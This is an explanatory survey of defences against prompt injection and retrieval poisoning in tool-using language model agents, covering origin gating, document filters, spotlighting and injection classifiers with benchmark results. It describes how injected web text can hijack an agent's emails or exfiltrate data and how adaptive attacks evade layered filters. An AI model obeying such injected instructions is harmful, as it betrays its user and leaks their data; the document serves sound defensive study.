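# Guardrails and verifier agents against prompt injection in language model agents that search, retrieve and use tools

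## How text an agent retrieves can change what it does

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as though the developer or the user had written them. In a chatbot, this can produce false or offensive text. The attack became more dangerous when developers began to give models tools. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading what they return, so an injected instruction can make it send an email or pay a bill.

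"Guardrails" is a loose term for the checks that developers put around a model. One example is a filter, which is a rule or classifier that flags or blocks suspicious text. Some guardrails are themselves language models. A guard agent inspects what passes into, out of or between the working models, and a verifier agent is a guard agent that approves or rejects a proposed action before it runs.

An employee might ask an office assistant, built as an agent that can search, read files and send email, to compare three supplier quotes and email a summary to a manager. Two of the quotes are in ordinary files. The third is on a web page that also contains text addressed to the assistant, and the employee never opens that page.

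### The agent loop

A language model's training data doesn't include very recent information, such as last week's supplier quotes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by fetching documents relevant to a request and placing them in the model's input before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. The system it describes searched 21 million short passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the closest matches to a question, then concatenated the question with each matching passage as input to a text generator.

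The designers of that system fixed the point at which it looked up text. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, use this to distinguish a pipeline from an agent. In an agent, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to look for and when to stop. Text it has already read can therefore influence what it reads next, as well as what it finally writes.

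In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program around the model assembles a prompt from its instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a function with stated arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without another call. The office assistant might search for the quotes, read one file and then the other, open the web page, send the email, and tell the employee that it has sent the summary.

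*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop in terms of the user's request q and the history Hₜ before step t. The agent proposes an action aₜ = (fₜ, θₜ), where fₜ names a tool and θₜ holds its arguments. The tool returns an observation oₜ, and appending the pair (aₜ, oₜ) to Hₜ gives the new history Hₜ₊₁. Every action depends on q and the whole history, so a page that the agent opens at step 4 is still in its input at step 9 unless the software has condensed the history, as Codex does when the prompt grows too long.

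### Instructions and data in one stream

Codex labels each item in the initial prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and predicts what comes next from that sequence. The labels can influence this prediction, but they cannot rule out any particular output.

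In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same design in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, writing that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with other data in a "unified input".

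Older computer systems also mixed commands with data. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a 1980s standard fixed this by moving the control commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fix was to set the structure of the command before adding the user's input, so that the database could never parse the input as a command. This fix doesn't work for language models, because natural language has no grammar that marks one sentence as an order and the next as information. David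 C therefore thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix when there may never be one.

Developers can train the model to respect the labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for how a model should rank conflicting instructions, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But it calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Developers also mark off retrieved text with delimiters and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

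Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, devised a test of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. The test set has 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction, the probe, into one part or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. *ASIDE* (2025), an attempt to build this separation into a model's architecture, later used the same test. Zverev and colleagues concluded that language models lack an explicit separation, and Narisetty and colleagues read their results as showing that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one. Newer models may well score higher, but a higher score would not guarantee separation in every case, and an attacker could exploit the cases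 where it fails.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoning

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first referred to direct injection, in which the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone places instructions in untrusted text and an agent that reads the text acts on them. Untrusted text here means anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as web pages, emails and tool results.

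Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. An attacker without access to any of these systems could carry it out by publishing a page that a search would find or by sending an email that an assistant would process. They listed harms including data theft, fraud and self-spreading messages, and warned that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions. In the office example, the employee is the victim despite having done nothing unusual.

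Poisoning is a different attack, though it can start from the same web page. The attacker plants documents in a searchable collection so that the model retrieves them and gives a false answer. Suppose the third supplier's page states a false delivery time but contains no instructions. The assistant summarises the page accurately and sends the manager the false time. A filter that looks for instructions finds none, and a verifier agent that checks the email finds what the employee asked for. Prompt injection can have the same outcome, since Greshake and colleagues also describe injected instructions that make a model summarise a document wrongly. The distinction still matters to anyone choosing a defence, because a method that detects injected instructions can miss false information.

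### What the attacker controls, and the damage

Narisetty and colleagues remark that disputes about whether a defence works are often about the threat model, the list of things the attacker can and cannot do. Wang and colleagues use a typical threat model, in which the attacker can write part of the outside content that the agent reads but cannot alter the user's request, the system instructions, the model that picks the actions or the code of the tools. Narisetty and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot alter the enforcement code, the program that applies a defence's rules. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including the defence, and can keep revising the attack.

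The assumption that the user's request can be trusted is weaker than it looks, because users may paste in text that someone else wrote. If the employee copies a paragraph of the attacker's text from a supplier's email into the request, a defence that treats the request as trusted will treat that paragraph as trusted too.

Malicious text can make an assistant take an unwanted action, such as deleting a file or placing an order nobody asked for, or exfiltrate data, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it. Narisetty and colleagues describe what is at risk as the integrity of actions and the confidentiality of data, respectively. Exfiltration usually needs a tool call too, but the call can look ordinary. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker may change only an argument, such as an address, without changing which tool the assistant uses. For example, the attack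 may add a recipient to an email the assistant was supposed to send. A web search can also leak data if the query contains a figure from a confidential contract.

### Where a defence can stand

The path from the employee's request to the sent email offers four places for a check.

1. Before retrieval, the developer can limit which sites and folders the assistant may draw on. The practice is called retrieval gating. If only approved suppliers' sites are on the list, a page planted elsewhere never enters the model's input, though a compromised page on an approved site still does.
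2. Before reading, a filter can block the page, or a sanitizer, a model that rewrites untrusted text, can remove the instructions and keep the quote.
3. Before a tool call, a verifier agent or a fixed rule in ordinary code outside the model can compare the proposed email with what the employee asked for.
4. Before data leaves, a check can ask whether this information may go to this recipient.

Sending an email passes through both of the last two points, which raise different questions. An email to the manager fits the task even if the payroll file is attached, but with that attachment it should not be sent.

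Tool calls can be checked before they run because the model doesn't run them itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and other code carries it out. For most tools, that code belongs to the developer, who can have a verifier agent check each request first. For some, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run the operation and usually finish before the developer's program sees the call. To have those calls checked beforehand, a developer has to run the tools locally or rely on the provider's checks.

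### Four measures

Testers judge defences mainly by four rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a defence wrongly flags.

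An example with invented counts shows how these can differ. Suppose a tester runs 50 office tasks without an attack, then pairs each task with two attacker goals to make 100 attack cases. The tester also passes 1,000 harmless pages through each filter in a separate test.

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30/100 (30%) | 45/50 (90%) | 70/100 (70%) | none |
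| Strict filter | 0/100 (0%) | 10/50 (20%) | 18/100 (18%) | 850/1,000 (85%) |
| Lenient filter | 28/100 (28%) | 45/50 (90%) | 69/100 (69%) | 2/1,000 (0.2%) |
| Accurate filter that drops whole pages | 3/100 (3%) | 44/50 (88%) | 35/100 (35%) | 10/1,000 (1%) |

The strict filter has the lowest attack success rate, but it makes the assistant useless. The lenient filter scores very well on benign utility and false positive rate because it blocks almost nothing. The accurate filter does well on all three of these measures but poorly on utility under attack, because when it catches an injected instruction it also removes the supplier's quote, which the assistant needs to finish the comparison. Utility under attack, used alone, would favour having no defence, since an agent can complete the employee's task and the attacker's in the same run.

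Authors count those double completions differently. In *AgentDojo*, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit the agent under attack only if it solves the user's task without any side effects from the attacker. Wang and colleagues credit it whenever it solves the user's task. If 20 of the 70 completed cases in the top row also gave the attacker what they wanted, the row would score 50% by the *AgentDojo* definition and 70% by Wang and colleagues' definition.

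A real filter has shown a trade-off similar to that of the strict filter in the table. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the filter cut the success rate of a static attack (one fixed in advance without regard to the defence) to 0% on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

A low attack success rate can also come from an agent that does little. In some trials in *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but it often put off financial actions when the request left details open. The experimenters changed the prompt to make it act. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often fail to carry out the injected instructions they accept.

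False positive rates also mislead because they apply per item, and an agent reads many items. At 1% per page, an assistant that opens 40 harmless pages has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, if the errors are independent. A rate per tool call or per task would be different.

An average attack success rate also does not reflect how severe each successful attack is. NIST tested five attacker goals and found an average success rate of 57%. The goals included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, and stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The script goal had both a high success rate and severe consequences, which the average does not show.

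## Choosing which documents and sites the agent may read

Retrieval gating can work by source or by document. A source rule limits which sites the agent may read, for example to a list of approved suppliers' sites. A document filter removes some search results before the model reads the rest. Google has designed source rules for the agent in its Chrome browser. Document filters come mostly from research on poisoning, so it is unclear how much they can do against injected instructions.

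### Origin sets in Chrome

A browser's same-origin policy stops a page from one origin (roughly a site's address, including the protocol and port) from reading or changing a page from another. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read a bank's page in another tab. An agent working in the browser weakens this protection because it may be able to read both pages and type into either, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gains the same access.

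Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's response, called Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps one list of read-only origins, whose content the agent may take in, and another of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. Many web pages contain iframes, which load content from elsewhere, such as advertisements. The model does not receive an iframe's content if the iframe's origin is on neither list.

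The planning model can propose a new origin but cannot add it. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. This function never receives web content, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. A variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that vets the agent's actions, checks any unlisted origin before the agent visits it or a page sends the browser there. The planning model can also use pages that the user has explicitly shared. Chrome similarly divides tool calls outside the web into reading and writing.

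Suppose the office assistant ran in such a browser, with the three suppliers' sites read-only and the company's webmail read-writable. If the third supplier's page hijacked the assistant, it could not send the assistant to the payroll system, because that origin is unrelated to comparing quotes. It could still make the assistant write a bad email, since the task needs webmail. The lists also would not keep the malicious page out, because the assistant has to read it to get the quote. Parker also mentions user reviews as a place where injected instructions appear, and a shop often serves its reviews from the same origin as its prices.

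Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affected users' tasks. This version limits where the agent can act, but it lacks the list for limiting what the agent reads.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026. When they asked Chrome's agent, Gemini, to summarise a page or answer questions about it, it read iframes from other origins. This is consistent with Chrome not enforcing a read-only list, but doesn't prove it, because a relevance check might reasonably admit a frame on the page the user asked about. They also found that Gemini's Auto Browse mode met the preconditions for stealing data across origins if an injection succeeded, though their own simple attempt to make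 it obey instructions on a page failed. They noted that it was unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. In April, they still placed Chrome with Gemini among the more powerful and riskier browser agents.

Later evidence does not establish whether the fuller version is running. The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, contains a switch for checks on navigation to new origins. Other settings control whether the check compares whole sites or individual origins, and whether it prompts the user or queries a server. Chromium still had tests for origin gating in August 2026, but the code does not show which settings Google has turned on for users. That month, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Google was limiting the agent to "origins strictly relevant to the immediate task",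 but did not mention a read-only list. Neither of Google's posts reports how often gating stops an attack or blocks a site that the user needed.

### Filtering documents with TRIS

Source rules are of little use when many people can write to the same collection, such as a company wiki. Document filters try to separate the good documents in such a collection from the bad ones. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) present a filter that sits between the search and the model. They tested it mainly against PoisonedRAG, a published attack that plants five passages for each target question. Part of each passage makes the search rank it highly, and the rest states a false answer.

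The search uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. TRIS then applies up to three checks to the 50 documents the search returns.

1. **Clustering.** TRIS converts the documents again with a different embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. If no cluster has a clear majority, it keeps everything.
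2. **Structural filtering.** It compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each remaining document. One measure is the Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If a question and an opening have ten distinct tokens each and share nine, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. TRIS discards documents that score above 0.8.
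3. **Consistency check.** A language model first answers the question without any documents. It then summarises what each document claims and judges whether the claim fits its own answer. TRIS drops a document only for a strong contradiction with no sign of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

By default, TRIS runs the consistency check only when the first two checks disagree. Munir and colleagues tested TRIS on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which contain real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

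| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

Accuracy nearly recovered on two of the sets. On HotpotQA, it stayed 16 points below its level without an attack. Munir and colleagues attribute this gap to the consistency check removing documents the model needed to combine.

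Most of the protection came from the structural filter, which by itself cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. The filter looks for a feature of one kind of poisoned document, so it did little against a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the search's embedding model and optimises the documents against it. The white-box attack succeeded about 74% of the time with no defence and 53% of the time with clustering and structural filtering. Clustering with a consistency check on every question reduced this to 27.8%. Running all three checks on every question gave the same white-box result, but raised the success rate of the ordinary attack from 3% to 9% because the consistency check sometimes removed clean documents. It also took about 15 seconds per question, compared with 12 milliseconds for clustering and structural filtering alone.

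Munir and colleagues also tested whether it helps to cluster documents with a different embedding model from the one used for search. They had expected it to help because the attacker had optimised the documents for the search model, but they found no significant difference on either dataset they tested, Natural Questions or HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, attack success was 32% with the second model and 33% with the search model.

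When the search returned only five documents, attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time despite TRIS, because the clusters were too small to be reliable. An assistant comparing three quotes would have even fewer documents. The consistency check also depends on the answer being in what the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, the check abstained every time, so it removed nothing wrongly but added no protection. The same would happen with a supplier's price from last week.

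### Why extra layers can fail together

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) spreads its checks across three stages. The first screens each document as it enters the collection, and the second re-ranks search results by how trustworthy they seem. In the third, three language models from different companies answer the question, and the system checks whether their answers agree. On a collection of 2.68 million passages, these stages cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%.

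The result did not hold when the attacker adapted to the first ring. All 500 poisoned documents in that test got past it, and the other two rings did not make up for this. The attack success rate on Natural Questions was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA it was 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

According to Mohanty and colleagues, this happens because the second and third rings both depend on the retrieved documents as a group. Once poisoned documents dominate that group, they distort the ranking, and all three models receive the same false evidence. In one condition, the models' agreement reached 0.96 while attack success approached 99%, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted wrong answers.

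Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that the later rings would work as long as poisoned documents made up less than half of the results, but the measured limits were 21%, 25% and 56%, depending on the collection. Attacks with one poisoned document among five results (20%) succeeded 13% of the time, and attacks with two succeeded 42% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that using models from different companies does not make the checks independent. They prefer the approach of an earlier defence, RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

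### Judging a document by its influence or its neighbours

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure how much each document changes the answer. The model answers once with all the retrieved documents and then once more with each document left out. RAGuard gives document *i* the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that document, and ΔHᵢ is the fall in the model's uncertainty when the document is absent. Suppose that removing a page leaves an answer with a similarity of 0.4 to the original and lowers the uncertainty by 0.6. The page scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. RAGuard removes the highest-scoring document before the model writes its final answer. With five documents, this takes six answers in place of one. RAGuard also trains the search itself to rank poisoned documents lower, but in the tests this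 alone left some attacks successful.

With the leave-one-out test in place, the measured attack success rate was zero, but the samples were small and the attacks were weak. In one comparison, only seven of the attacks on 69 questions (10.1%) succeeded without the test. Kumar and colleagues made their poisoned documents by having a language model rewrite real ones, and had not yet tried the stronger PoisonedRAG attack.

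RAGuard can miss two poisoned documents that make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and so neither looks influential. It might also remove the third supplier's harmless page, because that page is the only source of the third quote and the comparison changes a great deal without it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a page with a unique fact can trigger a false positive.

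*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that use several poisoned documents that support each other. It fetches ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. It then scores each group of three or more documents as relevance to the question × log(size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre. It deletes the group with the highest score, meaning one that is relevant, large and tightly packed.

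This is almost the reverse of the clustering step in TRIS, which keeps the largest group. The difference makes more sense given that five poisoned passages are a tenth of the 50 documents TRIS examines but half of GuardRAG's ten. Neither rule would be safe for an agent whose searches return varying numbers of results.

With GuardRAG, the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded between 0.8% and 8% of the time on the three question sets, averaged over six language models. Jiao and colleagues found that GuardRAG also removed 3–10% of the clean documents under that attack, and 11.4% in a separate test with no attack, where accuracy was 90%. When they added reworded versions of correct passages, it removed 35.6% of the clean documents and accuracy fell to 72%. Several legitimate pages that report the same fact can look like a coordinated attack. An attacker who optimised against GuardRAG succeeded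 23% of the time, compared with 77% when there was no defence.

### Keeping raw documents from the writer

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) change which agents read the documents. They argue that spotting a suspicious document isn't enough, because a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In their test, a model told to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information still endorsed the attacker's claim on 24% of questions, down from 34% without those instructions.

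Cordon-MAS splits the work among four components:

- An **extractor** is the only one that reads the raw documents. It turns them into cards, each with a single factual claim and its source.
- An **auditor** compares the claims on the cards. It gives each claim the risk score R = I × (1 − S), where I is the claim's influence on the answer and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects claims that score above 0.65.
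- A **gate** decides whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
- A **synthesizer** writes the answer from the approved claims and never reads the documents themselves.

A claim with an influence of 0.9 and support of 0.1 scores 0.81, so the auditor rejects it. If its support were 0.5, it would score 0.45 and pass.

Across five question sets, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Cordon-MAS and 27.5% against an undefended system. In a separate test, removing the auditor raised the average attack success rate from 6% to 41%, and removing the gate raised it to 29%.

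Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. It was more accurate on those it answered, and it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. Yu and colleagues regard a refusal as better than a silent error, which is reasonable for medical advice but less so for an office assistant that has to finish a task. The audit is also more likely to pass claims that several sources repeat. When poisoned documents supported each other, 70.3% of their claims passed the audit, and 63.3% of the attacks got through the whole system. A genuine quote that appears on only one supplier's page has no support from other sources, so its risk score equals its influence and the auditor may well reject it.

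### From false answers to hijacked tool calls

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), also separates poisoning from prompt injection. The five document filters target poisoning, and none of their studies measured whether an agent made a tool call that an attacker wanted. Munir and colleagues state that their planted documents contain false facts, not instructions, and Mohanty and colleagues treat injection as a related but separate problem. Kumar and colleagues place it outside their scope, though they suggest that RAGuard might catch some injected instructions because they could make the answer unstable. Yu and colleagues tested only attacks that promote false claims. Jiao and colleagues came closest, since one of their three attacks builds its documents from an injection template, but they scored it by whether a false phrase appeared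 in the answer.

Of the studies on what an agent may read, only Roesner and Kohlbrenner's gives results from injection tests on working agents. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode followed instructions on a test page, and the researchers used it to demonstrate data theft across origins. The same simple test failed against Claude for Chrome, Perplexity Comet and Chrome's Auto Browse because the models refused. These results show how the models responded, not how much an origin list reduces attacks. Parker says Google measures attack success with automated tests of Chrome's agent, but gives no numbers.

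There are good reasons to doubt that the document filters would do as well against injection. An attacker who wants a false answer often has to outweigh the true documents, which is why PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, but one page can be enough to deliver an instruction. If the third supplier's page holds a real quote and an instruction to copy the email to a stranger, its subject matches the other quotes and it contradicts nothing in the model's own knowledge, so clustering and consistency checks have little to detect. GuardRAG only deletes groups of three or more, so it would never delete this page alone. RAGuard compares answers, but the agent's comparison of the quotes could read the same with or without the instruction, even though the instruction adds a recipient to the email.

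The filters are also designed for a set of documents that answer the same question. An agent may act on one page before opening another, so a filter may have nothing to compare the first page with. Tran and colleagues call it an open question whether newer designs, including agentic retrieval, reduce attacks or merely change their form.

The separation in Cordon-MAS looks more promising for agents than its audit because it doesn't depend on finding the bad page. If the component that calls tools received only a supplier's name, a price and a delivery date, an instruction elsewhere on the page would not reach it. But the cards in Cordon-MAS also hold claims written in ordinary language, and a hijacked extractor could put an instruction there. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

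## Screening and cleaning text before the agent reads it

Retrieval gating can't keep out a page that the office assistant has to read, such as the third supplier's. To use the quote safely, a developer needs a step between the tool that fetches the page and the model that acts on it. The mildest version only marks the page as untrusted. Others flag it, delete part of it, copy out a few values or rewrite it completely.

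Classifiers often harm the user's tasks the most, even though they don't alter the text, because a program that receives a warning usually discards the whole page. In most of the tests, methods that changed the text more did not harm the tasks more.

### Marking the text as data

Spotlighting uses ordinary code to alter untrusted text before the agent's model reads it, so it needs no separate screening model. A system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything inside the altered text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) describes three forms. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, marking the text throughout. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which strong models can read directly.

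Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected request to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiting roughly halved this rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm to performance on four standard language tests. Encoding badly hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance because the model made decoding mistakes, but it had little effect on GPT-4's. They recommended at least datamarking and advised against delimiting, because an attacker who knew the system prompt could easily subvert it.

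Later tests of spotlighting on agents have mostly used delimiting, with poor results. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), spotlighting lowered attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 57.7% to 41.7%, but benign utility also fell, from 83.0% to 71.7%. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller drop in attack success with GPT-4.1, from 54.5% to 51.5%. These results are weak evidence of how well datamarking or encoding would work with a current agent.

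The reason marking works is also somewhat uncertain. Hines and colleagues attribute it to a continuous signal of where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar defence that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Its experiments suggested that this defence works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases. If so, the protection depends on how a model happens to tokenise an attack, which is a weaker basis than a learned distinction between marked text and instructions.

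### Flagging the text with a classifier

A trained classifier is a small model that only labels text. According to Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a widely used pair of classifiers, each model takes a string and labels it "benign" or "malicious". It doesn't receive the user's request. It can read at most 512 tokens at once, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel. The developer decides how the program responds to a warning. Usually it drops the flagged piece or the entire tool result.

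Meta's model card for the larger version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, reports that the model caught 97.5% of attacks in English when set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. The test set was private and consisted of direct attacks. On AgentDojo, at a setting that reduced utility by 3%, the new version prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for a detector from the security company ProtectAI.

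Meta kept false alarms down by having the classifier flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Many indirect injections fall into the dropped category. As Hines and colleagues point out, a request to transfer money can be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document, and it need not mention earlier instructions. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught only about 2% of the injections in one test on web agents.

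*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) addresses the opposite error, flagging harmless text as an attack. Li and Liu developed their classifier, later renamed PIGuard, after observing that detectors rely on trigger words. ProtectAI's detector labelled a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning as an attack, largely because of the word "ignore". Li and Liu built a test set, NotInject, of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three trigger words. The second version of ProtectAI's detector classified 56.6% of them correctly, and the first version of Prompt Guard classified 0.9% correctly.

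To remedy this, they first feed the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. They then have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences that use those tokens, add the sentences to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. This raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%. Detection of real attacks also rose, from 76.0% to 77.4%, whereas a standard method for removing such biases had lowered it by about ten points.

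PIGuard also did well in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, an independent comparison by Mozilla.ai. It caught 96% of injections in emails and 94% in tables. No other classifier did well on both. Sentinel caught 82% in emails but 2% in tables, and the second version of ProtectAI's classifier caught 58% and 4%. Three classifiers caught everything, but only because they flagged so much. Even PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless items, judging by its published precision and recall. Those items were the kind of requests people make to a chatbot, so the test doesn't show how often the classifiers would flag a harmless email or table.

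### Why harmless text causes false alarms

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often detectors flagged harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks that require tools. On AgentDojo, the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of the outputs and PIGuard flagged 29.5%. Since one task involves several outputs, blocking the flagged ones would have stopped 69.1% of tasks with ProtectAI's detector and 59.8% with PIGuard. The two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 0.6% and 0.0% of the outputs. On τ-bench, where tools return structured records, ProtectAI's detector flagged 66.9%.

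The same detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so testing it on those alone would not have revealed the problem with tool outputs. The flagged tool outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a confirmation about a password. Tool results are often short and full of codes and security vocabulary, which may be why a classifier trained mostly on prose misclassifies them as attacks.

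These rates help explain a result from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, in which an injection detector reduced attack success on τ-bench from 56.1% to zero but also cut benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%.

Manuals cause a different kind of false alarm because they contain real instructions. A printer manual, for example, includes instructions to open a panel and enter a code. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish instructions meant for a technician from instructions meant for the agent. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a multi-part defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, and most of the errors involved this kind of language, such as technical documentation describing system commands. Hines and colleagues describe a similar confusion in agents, called "accidental" injection, in which an agent acts on instructions that an honest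 author meant for a human reader.

Documents about attacks are harder still, because they may quote the wording that a classifier has learned to detect. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, including reports that discuss attack patterns. A simpler classifier based on patterns of characters and words flagged 51.9% at its default setting. Collections like this deliberately contain difficult cases. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which has 1,472 harmless prompts on similar subjects, warns that its false positive rates come from a stress test and should not be expected in ordinary use.

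Some tasks also require the agent to follow a third party's instructions. The employee might ask the assistant to place an order by following the instructions on a supplier's page. AgentDyn, a newer set of simulated tasks, includes legitimate instructions of this kind. Wang and colleagues compared their own defence with several others on AgentDyn and AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
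|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Spotlighting | 67.0% | 23.2% | 36.7% | 48.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 69.1% | 15.9% | 45.0% | 35.5% |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| ProtectAI | 46.4% | 7.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

One classifier lets the agent work but misses many attacks, while the other two stop nearly all attacks but also block much of the agent's work. With ProtectAI's detector, the agent completed only one task in 60 on AgentDyn. The results also depend on the agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded only 5.4% of the time without any defence, and Prompt Guard 2 lowered benign utility from 70.0% to 13.3%. False alarms alone don't easily explain that drop, since the same classifier barely lowered GPT-4o-mini's benign utility.

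### When most alarms are false

As an invented example, suppose one passage in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 95% of injections but also flags 5% of clean passages. In a million passages, 100 contain an injection, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean passages. So 95 of the 50,090 flagged passages, or about one in 527, contain an injection.

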